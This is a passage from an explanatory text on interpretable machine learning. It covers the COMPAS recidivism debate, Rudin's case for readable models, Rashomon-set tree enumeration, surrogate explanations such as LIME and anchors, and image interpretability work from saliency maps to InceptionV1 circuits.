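ProPublica's central complaint was that COMPAS erred differently for Black and white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it gave a medium or high score to 44.8% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it gave a low score to a larger share of white defendants than of Black defendants. Angelino and colleagues found nearly the same gaps in the predictions of their rule lists.

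The researchers left race out of the data for this comparison, after first including it and finding that none of the best lists used it. Judging from the readable rules, the gaps seem to arise because more Black defendants match rules about youth and prior offences. Black defendants in these records tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 earlier crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. COMPAS might produce its gaps in the same way, but outsiders cannot check because its formula is secret.

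Seeing how a gap arises does not show whether it is fair. A person's record depends partly on where the police patrol and whom they arrest, so a rule about prior offences carries any bias in that record into the prediction. Angelino and colleagues claim only that a transparent model is much easier to debate, not that their lists are fair.

They also warn against using the lists to make policy, because the lists are not causal models and do not account for some mistakes being worse than others. The third rule shows that people with more than three prior offences were often charged again, but not whether detaining them, or offering them treatment or work, would prevent crime. The list also treats wrongly flagging someone and missing someone who reoffends as equally bad, which many courts would reject. The pneumonia researchers had given the two errors very different weights.

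### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin, who helped develop CORELS, used the COMPAS result in a broader argument that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models instead of explanations of opaque ones. The argument relies largely on the claim that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict when the data consists of meaningful variables. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, Rudin found that the performance of different methods differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting those improved the predictions more than changing the method did.

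Rudin argues that if a separate explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, nobody would need the model. If the explanation matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and a user may not know which ones.

Opaque models are also harder to use correctly. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges must consider it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. Data entry errors are another risk. If clerks get 1% of answers wrong and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of 130-question surveys will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of surveys for a model with three inputs.

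Rudin also sees a conflict of interest. A company can charge for a secret model but not for three rules that anyone can copy, and the defendant, rather than the company, is harmed if a wrong prediction leads to a longer prison sentence. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, governments should ban opaque models whenever an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

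The weaker proposal would be much easier to enforce than a ban, which would require regulators to decide what counts as equally accurate, on which data and by which measure. The COMPAS comparison shows how much can depend on a single cut-off. Rudin acknowledges that a ban could discourage companies from developing useful models if governments applied it too broadly, and that interpretable models often take more computation and expertise to build.

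COMPAS is a somewhat awkward example for the argument that complexity adds no accuracy, because its formula may be simple but secret. In that case, the comparison with CORELS shows only that secrecy added no accuracy. Random forests and other opaque methods provide better evidence about complexity, since they did no better than the rule lists on the same records.

### Why accurate simple models might be common

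Rudin uses the Rashomon set to explain why simple models so often do well. This set contains all models of a given class that fit the data almost as well as the best one. Breiman borrowed the name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

Many models with different forms may be about equally accurate on a finite dataset, as the COMPAS comparison shows. Rudin argues that if this set of good models is large and its members make varied predictions, it probably also contains simpler models that approximate some of the others. An accurate, readable model is then likely to exist, although it may be hard to find.

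This is a reason to expect simple models, but Rudin does not present it as a proof. A set could contain a vast number of complicated models and no simple ones. The argument seems most convincing when outcomes are hard to predict. On the COMPAS data, every method was wrong about a third of the time, so many different models could be equally accurate. In the chess dataset that Holte studied, by contrast, near-perfect accuracy was possible, and one-variable rules did not come close to it.

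A large Rashomon set also has a drawback for the people the models classify. In three of the ten training runs, CORELS produced a list with an extra rule that predicted "yes" for people aged 23–25 with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old with three prior offences gets "yes" from that list and "no" from the one above. Each list was provably the best for its training sample, so the prediction for this person depended on which tenth of the records the researchers had held back.

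### Problems with the data

The COMPAS comparison has a more basic weakness in its data. Barenstein found a mistake in the ProPublica file of 7,214 people from which Angelino and colleagues took their records. ProPublica collected criminal records up to about the end of March 2016, so it could follow people for two years only if they had received their score by 1 April 2014. ProPublica removed people with later scores if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had. As a result, the file contained 998 reoffenders who did not belong in it.

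| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Reoffended within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Accuracy of COMPAS | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Accuracy of predicting "no" for everyone | 54.9% | 63.8% |
| People with medium or high scores who reoffended | 61% | 52% |

Correcting the records barely changes the accuracy of COMPAS, but it raises the accuracy of predicting "no" for everyone. COMPAS beats that baseline by about 10 percentage points in the original file and by only 2 in the corrected one, so matching COMPAS is less impressive than it first appeared. The 66.5% accuracy of the CORELS lists comes from the uncorrected records, so it is not comparable with the 63.8% in the last column.

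However, accuracy alone makes COMPAS look worse than it is. In the corrected file, it gives medium or high scores to about 63% of those who reoffended and 32% of those who did not, so it separates the two groups to some extent. Predicting "no" for everyone identifies no reoffenders. The racial gap among people who did not reoffend is the same in both files, because the correction removes only reoffenders.

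Other criticisms concern what the records measure. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarises objections that Bao and colleagues raised in 2021, including that the outcome is a biased measure of reoffending, that there is no reliable record of actual reoffending to correct it against, and that other variables in the data contain racial bias. The file records new charges, but people can commit crimes without being charged. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) adds that the data do not clearly indicate whether defendants were in jail or free before trial, and repeats advice against using COMPAS to demonstrate new fairness methods. *Beyond Incompatibility* used the data with a warning, to allow comparison with earlier results.

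These problems weaken the COMPAS result as evidence that simple models are generally as accurate as complex ones. If the recorded outcomes are noisy and biased, a better model may show little advantage. The criticism of COMPAS still holds, since Northpointe's formula had no visible advantage on these records either.

### Does readability cost accuracy on tables?

Angelino and colleagues also predicted whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they stopped and searched. On one set of these records, logistic regression and two opaque methods found the largest share of weapons but also raised the most false alarms. CORELS found a middling share with relatively few false alarms. Which model is better depends on how a police force weighs a missed weapon against a needless search.

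In a 2018 competition on credit risk, the organisers told entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well, and an additive model by Rudin and colleagues won a prize. In the pneumonia study, the additive model was at least as accurate as random forests. But the single rule list for stroke and the falling rule list for spam both scored lower than random forests.

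The results depend a good deal on the form of the readable model. In these studies, additive models with dozens of curves have usually been about as accurate as opaque methods, while lists of a few rules have sometimes been less accurate. This does not refute Rudin, who claims only that a trade-off is not inevitable and allows the definition of "interpretable" to vary from field to field. But her claim is hard to test, because whenever a short list is less accurate than an opaque model, someone can reply that another readable model might have matched the opaque one.

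Research from 2026, such as work on ParamBoost, has added to the evidence for additive models. The newest work on decision trees mostly addresses a different problem, how to find the best small trees quickly.

### Finding and listing near-optimal trees

Trees are harder to search than rule lists because they can branch on both sides. With only 20 yes/no variables, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four. Programs such as GOSDT and STreeD can still find a provably best tree for many datasets, using a score like the one in CORELS, with a penalty for each leaf.

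Other programs list the whole Rashomon set. The user chooses a tolerance, such as 3%. If the best tree scores 0.300, the set contains every tree that scores 0.309 or less. The user can then search the set for a tree that avoids a certain variable or has smaller racial gaps in its errors. TreeFARMS, from 2022, lists every tree in the set. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes a program that generates the trees in order of score, starting with the best, so the user can stop at any point.

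Exact methods can be very slow. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, give up the guarantee of completeness for speed. When their program, PRAXIS, considers a split, it quickly builds a good tree on each side and adds the two scores. If the total is over the limit, it discards the split. CORELS discards a partial list only when no extension could be optimal, but PRAXIS may discard a split that a better pair of subtrees would have brought under the limit. Every tree PRAXIS returns belongs in the set, but it can miss others that also belong.

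On each of 22 datasets where an exact method also finished, PRAXIS found at least 98% of the trees on average. The table compares its running times with those of the two exact programs and RESPLIT, another approximate program. A dash means the program exceeded 90 hours or 200 GB of memory.

| Dataset | Cases | Yes/no variables | PRAXIS | RESPLIT | SORTeD | TreeFARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
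| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 0.09 seconds | 12 seconds | 7 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | 35 seconds | 43 minutes | 34 hours | – |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | 40 minutes | – | – | – |

PRAXIS is also useful for finding a single tree. With a tolerance of 3%, its best tree matched the score of the provably best tree on every dataset where both PRAXIS and STreeD finished. On a dataset of news articles, PRAXIS found its best tree in under three minutes, while STreeD took more than 20 hours.

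All these programs need yes/no variables, so someone first has to choose where to divide a quantity such as age, as Angelino and colleagues did by hand. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) removed that step by considering every possible dividing point. Moving a dividing point changes the prediction only for people who end up on the other side, and the program uses this to save time. Suppose a tree scores one point for each mistake plus the penalty for leaves, and the limit is 75 points. If the best tree that divides people at age 30 scores 85, any dividing point that moves fewer than ten people to the other side must also be over the limit, so the program can skip it.

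The exact version of ArborEnum still exceeded 100 hours or 128 GB of memory on some datasets, but faster approximate versions found nearly all the trees. The experiments also showed that a few hand-picked dividing points can miss good trees. As the program added more points, it found more good trees, and on some datasets new variables kept appearing late in the search.

These programs do not directly test Rudin's explanation for why simple models do well. Rudin compares a model with the most accurate model of any kind, such as a large collection of boosted trees, while PRAXIS and ArborEnum compare small trees with the best small tree. On two datasets, PRAXIS found more than a million trees that were better than the best one RESPLIT found. Many good small trees can therefore exist, but all of them could still be less accurate than an opaque model.

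The number of people who received conflicting predictions from different good trees also grew as ArborEnum added dividing points, and it leveled off later than the number of variables did. A court that adopted one of these trees would have to justify choosing it over others that fit the records almost equally well but classify some defendants differently.

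## Explaining an opaque model with a simpler one

The rule lists from CORELS make predictions themselves. A readable model can also serve as a surrogate, meaning that it describes another model, as TREPAN's trees described neural networks. A mistake in a rule list used for decisions gives someone a wrong prediction, while a mistake in a surrogate leads people to believe something false about the model that still makes the decisions. The best-known dispute over such a mistake concerns ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS.

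### ProPublica's regression

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in May 2016, describes the logistic regression behind part of the news organisation's claim of bias. The reporters fitted it to 6,172 defendants from Broward County. The regression did not predict crime. It predicted whether COMPAS had given a defendant a medium or high score instead of a low one. These were its main weights, in log odds:

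| Variable | Weight |
|---|---|
| Constant | −1.526 |
| Under 25 | +1.308 |
| Over 45 | −1.356 |
| Each prior offence | +0.269 |
| Reoffended within two years | +0.686 |
| Black | +0.477 |

A white man aged 25 to 45 who faced a felony charge, had no prior offences and did not reoffend has a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score, because only the constant applies to him. For a Black man who is otherwise the same, the log odds are −1.049 and the chance is 25.9%, which is 45% higher. This matches ProPublica's report that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, but the figure is specific to this baseline. If both men had five prior offences, their chances would be 45.5% and 57.3%, so the Black man's chance would be 26% higher.

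The regression's race weight cannot be a weight inside COMPAS, because race is not among the survey's questions, as ProPublica reported. The regression also included whether people later reoffended, which nobody knew when COMPAS scored them. The regression is therefore better understood as a comparison of similar defendants than as a copy of the COMPAS formula. The race weight might reflect answers about work or education that differ between Black and white defendants. It might also arise because the regression models the effect of age poorly.

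### The rebuttal

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argued that ProPublica had described the effect of age on the score badly. Northpointe's guide for practitioners presents the raw score as a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest and several subscales on subjects such as criminal record, work and drug use. The company later converts this raw score to a scale of 1 to 10. Only the two ages can lower the raw score. Someone arrested for the first time, with the least risky answers on every subscale, should therefore have the lowest raw score possible at that age.

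The researchers plotted raw scores against age and traced the bottom edge of the points. The edge was bent, though it would have been straight if the guide's formula were exact. For the general reoffending score, it fell by 0.056 points a year until about age 33, by 0.033 until about 50 and by 0.021 after that. For the violence score, it fell by 0.205 points a year until about 22 and by only 0.026 after 48.

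This method has an advantage over regression, which can use age as a stand-in for survey answers that are missing from the data but vary with age. The method assumes that those answers contribute nothing at the bottom edge. The researchers could only partly check this assumption because they had the criminal record items for the general score but none of the 22 items on work, education and drug use.

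ProPublica had divided age into three bands, so its regression treated a man of 26 and a man of 44 alike. On the reconstructed curve, the younger man's raw score is about 0.78 points higher. If Black defendants within a band tend to be younger, part of the effect of youth appears in the regression as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues had wrongly said in the article's preprint, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), that ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age. They could correct this error because ProPublica had published its regression.

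Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from the COMPAS general score and trained several models to predict what was left, with and without race as an input. Adding race reduced the typical error of a linear model from 0.573 to 0.562 and that of boosted trees from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

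These small reductions are weaker evidence than they seem. When scores vary widely within each group, ignoring even a meaningful difference between groups raises the overall error only slightly. If two groups of equal size differed by 0.22 points on average, ignoring that difference would raise the linear model's error by about as much as leaving out race did. On the researchers' curve, an age difference of about four years changes the score by 0.22 points for people under 33.

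The rebuttal shows that ProPublica's regression cannot establish that COMPAS depends on race beyond race's links with age and criminal history, but it does not show that COMPAS has no such dependence. ProPublica also found that COMPAS wrongly gave higher scores to Black defendants more often than to white ones, and this finding does not rely on the regression. Rudin and colleagues respond that a model using only age is just as unfair by that measure.

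### What the secret formula leaves open

Northpointe replied that the guide's formula was an informal description and that agencies using COMPAS can see how it works. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answered that defendants cannot see how it works. They also took the reply as a sign that the formula does transform age, as they had conjectured.

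A more damaging objection from Northpointe was that Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, whereas COMPAS counts arrests. Using charges, they had found a surprisingly weak link between the general score and criminal history. When they counted arrests instead, a somewhat clearer pattern appeared, so their earlier finding may have come partly from using the wrong input.

equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* also objects that most of the 137 survey items are not used in the risk score, and the rejoinder accepts that the violence score uses at most 26. This weakens Rudin's argument about data entry errors, because at her assumed error rate of 1%, only about 23% of sets of 26 answers would contain a mistake.

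Outsiders cannot explain some individual scores. One person with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including attempted armed robbery, had the lowest possible violence score. Someone may have entered the wrong data, or the formula may give that score even with correct data. In March 2020, Rudin and colleagues wrote that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent. The researchers could not verify their reconstruction without the formula and the missing survey answers.

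### LIME: a linear model around one prediction

ProPublica had only the scores that COMPAS had already given and could not ask it to score an invented defendant. Researchers who can run a model on any input have better options. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains one prediction at a time. For a document, it works like this:

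1. List the words in the document.
2. Make several thousand copies, deleting a random selection of words from each.
3. Run the opaque model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight according to its similarity to the original.
5. Choose a few words and fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the presence or absence of those words.

The fit in step 5 minimises

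Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the opaque model's output for copy z, g(z) is the linear model's and π(z) is the copy's weight. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ is a width that the user chooses. A copy at distance σ counts 37% as much as the original, and one at twice that distance counts about 2%.

In one test, the opaque model sorted newsgroup messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. It classified 94% of held-back messages correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, a quirk of the data that would not help the model elsewhere.

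The explanation depends partly on chance because the copies are altered at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A linear model may also fit badly if the opaque model's behaviour changes sharply even among similar documents. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result.

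*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced a related method, SHAP. It gives each input variable a share of the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction. The share is the variable's average effect over every order in which the variables could be added. Calculating this exactly is usually too slow, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the general-purpose approximation assumes the variables are independent. The approximation may therefore use the model's outputs for impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year criminal record.

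### Anchors: a rule that fixes the prediction

LIME does not tell users how far an explanation extends. Someone who learns that "not" made one film review positive may wrongly expect it to do the same in the next. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced the linear model with an if-then rule that almost guarantees the prediction wherever it applies. They judge such a rule by two measures:

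- **precision:** the share of generated cases satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the original case
- **coverage:** the share of all cases that satisfy the rule

An anchor needs a precision of at least 95%, and the program looks for the one with the greatest coverage:

1. Start with an empty rule, which covers every case.
2. Create candidates by adding one condition that is true of the original case.
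3. Generate cases that satisfy each candidate, run the model on them and estimate the precision. Run more cases where it is hard to tell which candidates are best.
4. Keep the ten most precise candidates. If any is an anchor with greater coverage than the best one so far, record it.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the candidates kept, discarding any that cover no more than the recorded anchor. Stop when none remain.

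One of the researchers' models used 400 boosted trees to predict whether people released from prison would be arrested again. For one person, the anchor for "not rearrested" consisted of no prior offences, no prison violations and a crime that was not against property. The invented counts below show how the search might reach this anchor.

| Rule so far | Cases covered, of 10,000 | Predicted "not rearrested" | Precision | Coverage |
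|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 100% |
| No prior offences | 3,000 | 2,160 | 72% | 30% |
| … and no prison violations | 1,200 | 1,044 | 87% | 12% |
| … and crime not against property | 480 | 466 | 97% | 4.8% |

The last rule qualifies as an anchor. Its coverage of 4.8% is realistic, since that was the average for this model's anchors, but the rule gives no information about the other 95.2% of cases. Its precision measures agreement with the model, not with what happened to people after their release. Ten well-chosen anchors together covered about half the cases.

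Under another anchor, the model predicted rearrest for unmarried Black men with one to five prior offences whose crime was not against property. The researchers concluded that the model would be unfair in bail decisions. Their evidence about race is better than ProPublica's because the program holds race fixed and takes the values of features outside the rule from other people's records. Adding a condition on race should therefore raise the rule's precision only if the model responds to race.

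In a study with 26 students, anchors made the students more cautious. After seeing one explanation of a model that predicted income, students with an anchor answered 43% of questions about its other predictions and got them all right. Students with a LIME explanation answered 89% and got 68% of those right, so they gave more correct answers but also many wrong ones. For a model that predicted rearrest, about 98% of both groups' answers were right, and the LIME group answered more than twice as many questions.

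Anchors are least useful for borderline predictions. One model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine conditions, including his country, race and occupation. Almost any change to his record would have changed the prediction, so the rule applied to few other people.

### Why agreement does not establish the reason

Suppose an opaque model flags 400 of 1,000 defendants, namely everyone with more than three prior offences. An analyst who cannot see this rule tries two surrogates:

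| Surrogate's rule | Flagged by both | Flagged by neither | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than two prior offences | 400 | 500 | 90% |
| Lives in the northern district | 350 | 550 | 90% |

The first surrogate uses the right variable with a slightly wrong threshold. The second uses a variable that is not one of the model's inputs, and works only because most people with long records happen to live in the north. A researcher cannot tell them apart by measuring fidelity, even on more defendants from the same county.

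If the analyst can run the model, they can change a defendant's address while keeping the record the same. The output doesn't change, which shows that the model does not use the address. Data from another county can also help. If 40% of people there live in the north and 40% have more than three prior offences, but the two are unrelated, the second surrogate's fidelity falls to 52%.

Rudin makes the same point about race. A surrogate that explains predictions by whether the defendant is Black could match a model that uses only age and criminal history, because all three are correlated. She proposes calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The term would suit ProPublica's regression, which accurately summarises who received higher scores even if it misidentifies the reason.

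Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, warn that LIME and SHAP can still give misleading results when variables are correlated, even though both methods run the model. They add that classifiers with similar accuracy on the same data may produce very different rankings of which variables matter. These differences need not be errors, since the classifiers may use different variables, but a ranking for one model may not apply to another.

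### Five rules for confident predictions

Most surrogates imitate yes-or-no outputs, which treat a predicted risk of 51% the same as one of 99%. *Explaining Confident Black-Box Predictions* (Yao, Levi and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks everyone by predicted risk and looks for rules that pick out the people near the top. The program trains a random forest to predict the ranks and turns the branches of its trees into candidate rules. It starts with the highest-ranking rules and tries 500 random swaps, usually keeping those that raise the average rank of the people covered.

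The results contain at most five rules, each with up to four conditions. The paper calls them rule lists, but the order of the rules does not affect who is covered, since a person needs to match only one. One candidate rule for diabetes covered people with both heart disease and high cholesterol. They made up 7% of the data and had an average rank of 0.902, where 1 is the highest predicted risk.

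Yao and colleagues tested the method on random forests trained on six datasets, including diabetes, loans and reoffending. They asked for rules covering 10% or 20% of people. At 10%, a perfect choice would have an average rank of 0.95 and a random choice 0.5. Across both settings, the best lists achieved 92.6% of the possible improvement over a random choice, which at 10% coverage would mean an average rank of about 0.917.

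Five rules of four conditions can still be a lot to read. The researchers also tried checklists, which apply when a person meets, say, at least three of four conditions, much like the M-of-N rules of the 1990s. These achieved 92.3% of the possible improvement, so the shorter form lost very little performance. Both forms show where a model is confident but not why, since a rule about cholesterol could rank people well even if the forest relied on a correlated variable.

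### When a surrogate is useful

Rudin would replace opaque models in high-stakes decisions, but this is not always possible. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that readable rule-based models almost never suit text or images, and a journalist or defendant has no power to replace a court's software. In such cases, a surrogate may be the only way to investigate the model.

A simpler model's findings are most useful when someone can check them by other means. After LIME flagged the word "Posting", the researchers could count how often it appeared in each class. ProPublica's regression linked race to risk scores, but nobody outside Northpointe could check the formula that produced them.

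Researchers who build a surrogate also need to measure and state its error, and a single fidelity figure is not enough. Towell and Shavlik's extracted rules rarely reproduced their network's mistakes, so anyone investigating a model's failures needs a separate figure for how often the surrogate reproduces them. Users also need to know whether other surrogates fit equally well but give different reasons. In 2019, for example, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici considered every model of a chosen kind that approximated COMPAS scores well, and found which depended most and least on race.

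## Image recognition: from heat maps to circuits

Rules about patients and defendants can refer to asthma or prior offences because someone recorded those facts beforehand. Photographs come without such records. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and a reader can't tell what it shows from a condition such as "the red value of pixel 30,412 is above 0.6". Such conditions aren't much use to a rule-learning program either, because a slight camera movement shifts a car onto different pixels and the conditions no longer match. A useful rule about images would have to refer to larger things, such as wheels and windows, which a program would first need some way to detect.

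Computer vision researchers used to design such detectors by hand, but AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, learned its own. In 2012 it won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its five best guesses missed the correct category for 15.3% of photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Many similar networks followed, and The Register (2019) reports that by 2017 most of them scored over 95% in the contest.

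Convolutional networks apply the same small grid of weights at every position in an image, so a wheel detector works wherever the wheel is. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what the layers of one such network, AlexNet, responded to. They found that early layers detected edges and deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns, as Barez and colleagues recount. The network had learned these patterns in training, without anyone specifying or labelling them. Researchers disagreed about whether to work around these learned features, replace them or try to interpret them.

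### Saliency maps and the randomisation test

A saliency map is a heat map that colours each pixel by its estimated influence on the network's output. The simplest kind shows how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score for a category such as "dog". Guided backpropagation, a popular variant, produces sharper pictures by discarding negative contributions as it works backwards through the network. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer and produces a coarse patch of colour.

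A heat map that highlights a dog's face does not by itself show that the network recognised the face, because a method that only highlighted strong outlines would often produce a similar map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting at the output, and recomputing the maps after each step. A network with random weights cannot recognise dogs, so a map that explains how the trained network does it should change.

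The simple maps and Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised the network's upper layers, which combine simple patterns into categories, but guided backpropagation gave nearly the same picture. Some of the maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard program that involves no training. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels, and some methods again gave similar maps for these networks and for those trained on the correct labels.

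Passing these tests is a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still mislead. Rudin also objected that a map shows which pixels matter but not how the network uses them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight almost the same parts of a photograph of a dog. Someone who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing.

### Prototypes and named concepts

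Rudin also worked on image networks that were readable by design. Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues, including Rudin, presented one called ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That* (2019). Its conditions are pictures. For a task with 200 species of bird, the network learned 10 prototypes per species, each of them a patch of a training photograph. Given a new photograph, it finds the patch that best matches each prototype and scores the match:

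similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here d is the distance between the network's internal representations of the two patches, and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when d is zero. The network multiplies each similarity score by a weight and adds the results to get a point total for each species. A user can then see, for example, that most of a bird's points for woodpecker came from the resemblance between its head and the head in one training photograph.

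ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks built on the same base, and with some bases it was slightly more accurate. Its weakness is the distance d, because although the final sum is easy to follow, an ordinary convolutional network computes the representations that d compares. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) made imperceptible changes to a photograph that caused a prototype of a bird's head to match the bird's belly. Compressing images also shifted the similarity scores. In *HIVE*, a study with human participants, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2022) found that people's judgments of similarity often differed from the network's similarity scores, and that participants tended to believe predictions that came with explanations even when the predictions were wrong.

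Concept bottleneck models explain their predictions in words instead of pictures. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh, Thao Nguyen and colleagues trained a network with two stages. The first predicts concepts that people have chosen and labelled, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and the second predicts the species from those concepts alone. With 112 concepts, their best version identified about 80% of birds correctly, compared with about 82% for an ordinary network. When grading arthritis from knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy.

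The design also lets a specialist correct the network during a prediction. If the first stage misses a bone spur, a radiologist can enter the right value and the second stage recalculates the grade. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

However, the concepts may not mean what their labels suggest. The first stage usually outputs a number such as 0.37 instead of a yes or no, and the exact number can carry information unrelated to the label. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues called this leakage in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) and showed that the second stage could use it to make predictions that the named concepts alone would not support. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues found that the predictions for a concept often depended on parts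 of the image unrelated to it. The method also requires a lot of labelling. People have to choose the concepts in advance and mark them on thousands of images, and the network can use only the concepts they chose.

### Three claims about InceptionV1

A group at OpenAI led by Chris Olah, who later coined the name mechanistic interpretability for this kind of research, tried to identify the concepts that a network had learned by itself. They chose InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014 with around 10,000 neurons. Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Thread*, proposed going through the neurons one at a time and studying the connections between them. The task resembles working out how an undocumented computer program works. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, divides it into two steps, first understanding what every neuron stands for and then using that to understand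 the weights that connect them.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims about neural networks:

1. Internal features are the basic units of a network. Each corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, and often to a single neuron.
2. Weights connect these internal features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
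3. Similar internal features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

The essay calls the claims speculative and compares them with three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. Many researchers doubted even the first claim, partly because of evidence that image networks depend heavily on texture. The Register's report describes these networks failing when someone removes or distorts an object's texture, which would be unexpected if they recognised wheels and ears by their shape.

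Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim. They had seen two families of simple detectors in several networks, including AlexNet and some trained to recognise places instead of objects. One family responds to curves, and the other to boundaries with fine detail on one side and a smooth or blurred area on the other, which often mark the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. The researchers hadn't expected this second family and had to invent a name for it, "high-low frequency detectors", so a concept bottleneck would probably have left it out.

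### The car detector as a rule

One neuron in the middle layers of InceptionV1 responds to cars. Olah and colleagues traced its strongest inputs to three neurons in the layer before, which respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights depend on position. Windows raise the car neuron's activation if they are in the upper part of the area it covers and lower it if they are in the lower part. Wheels do the reverse, and car bodies count mainly towards the bottom. Written as a rule, the circuit would be roughly:

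*If there are windows above, and a car body, and wheels below, then there is a car.*

This looks like a line from a rule list, except that the network learned the conditions as well as the rule. Each condition has its own circuit, so a researcher can then ask how the network detects a wheel, much as a physician could ask MYCIN how it reached a conclusion.

The likeness is not exact because the weights and activations are graded. Suppose that each part has a strength from 0 to 1, and that the car neuron adds 4 × windows above, 3 × body and 4 × wheels below, subtracts 3 × windows below and 3 × wheels above, and then subtracts 6. A negative total becomes zero. These numbers are invented, but they show how such a neuron behaves:

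| Picture | Strength of the parts | Total | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car seen from the side | Windows above 0.9, body 0.8, wheels below 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Van with hardly any windows | Windows above 0.1, body 1.0, wheels below 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Blurred car | Windows above 0.5, body 0.5, wheels below 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Car upside down | Windows below 0.9, body 0.8, wheels above 1.0 | −9.3 | 0 |

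The van meets only two of the rule's three conditions and still gets a weak response, while the blurred car partly meets all three and gets none. If every part were either fully present or absent, and nothing were in the wrong place, this neuron would compute "at least 2 of 3", the kind of rule that Towell and Shavlik extracted in 1993. But InceptionV1's neurons often take intermediate values, so any if-then version of the circuit is an approximation. Such a version also leaves out many smaller weights from other neurons.

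Other circuits resemble more complicated rules. InceptionV1 has separate series of neurons for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. Over several layers each series inhibits the other, and then both feed into neurons that respond to a head facing either way. This is close to the rule "left or right, but not both". Olah and colleagues point out that such accounts are falsifiable, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They left that test of the dog-head circuit to later work.

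### Ten neurons for curves

The group's most thorough study, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), examined ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that each respond to curves in a different orientation. The researchers expected the work to take a week, but it took months.

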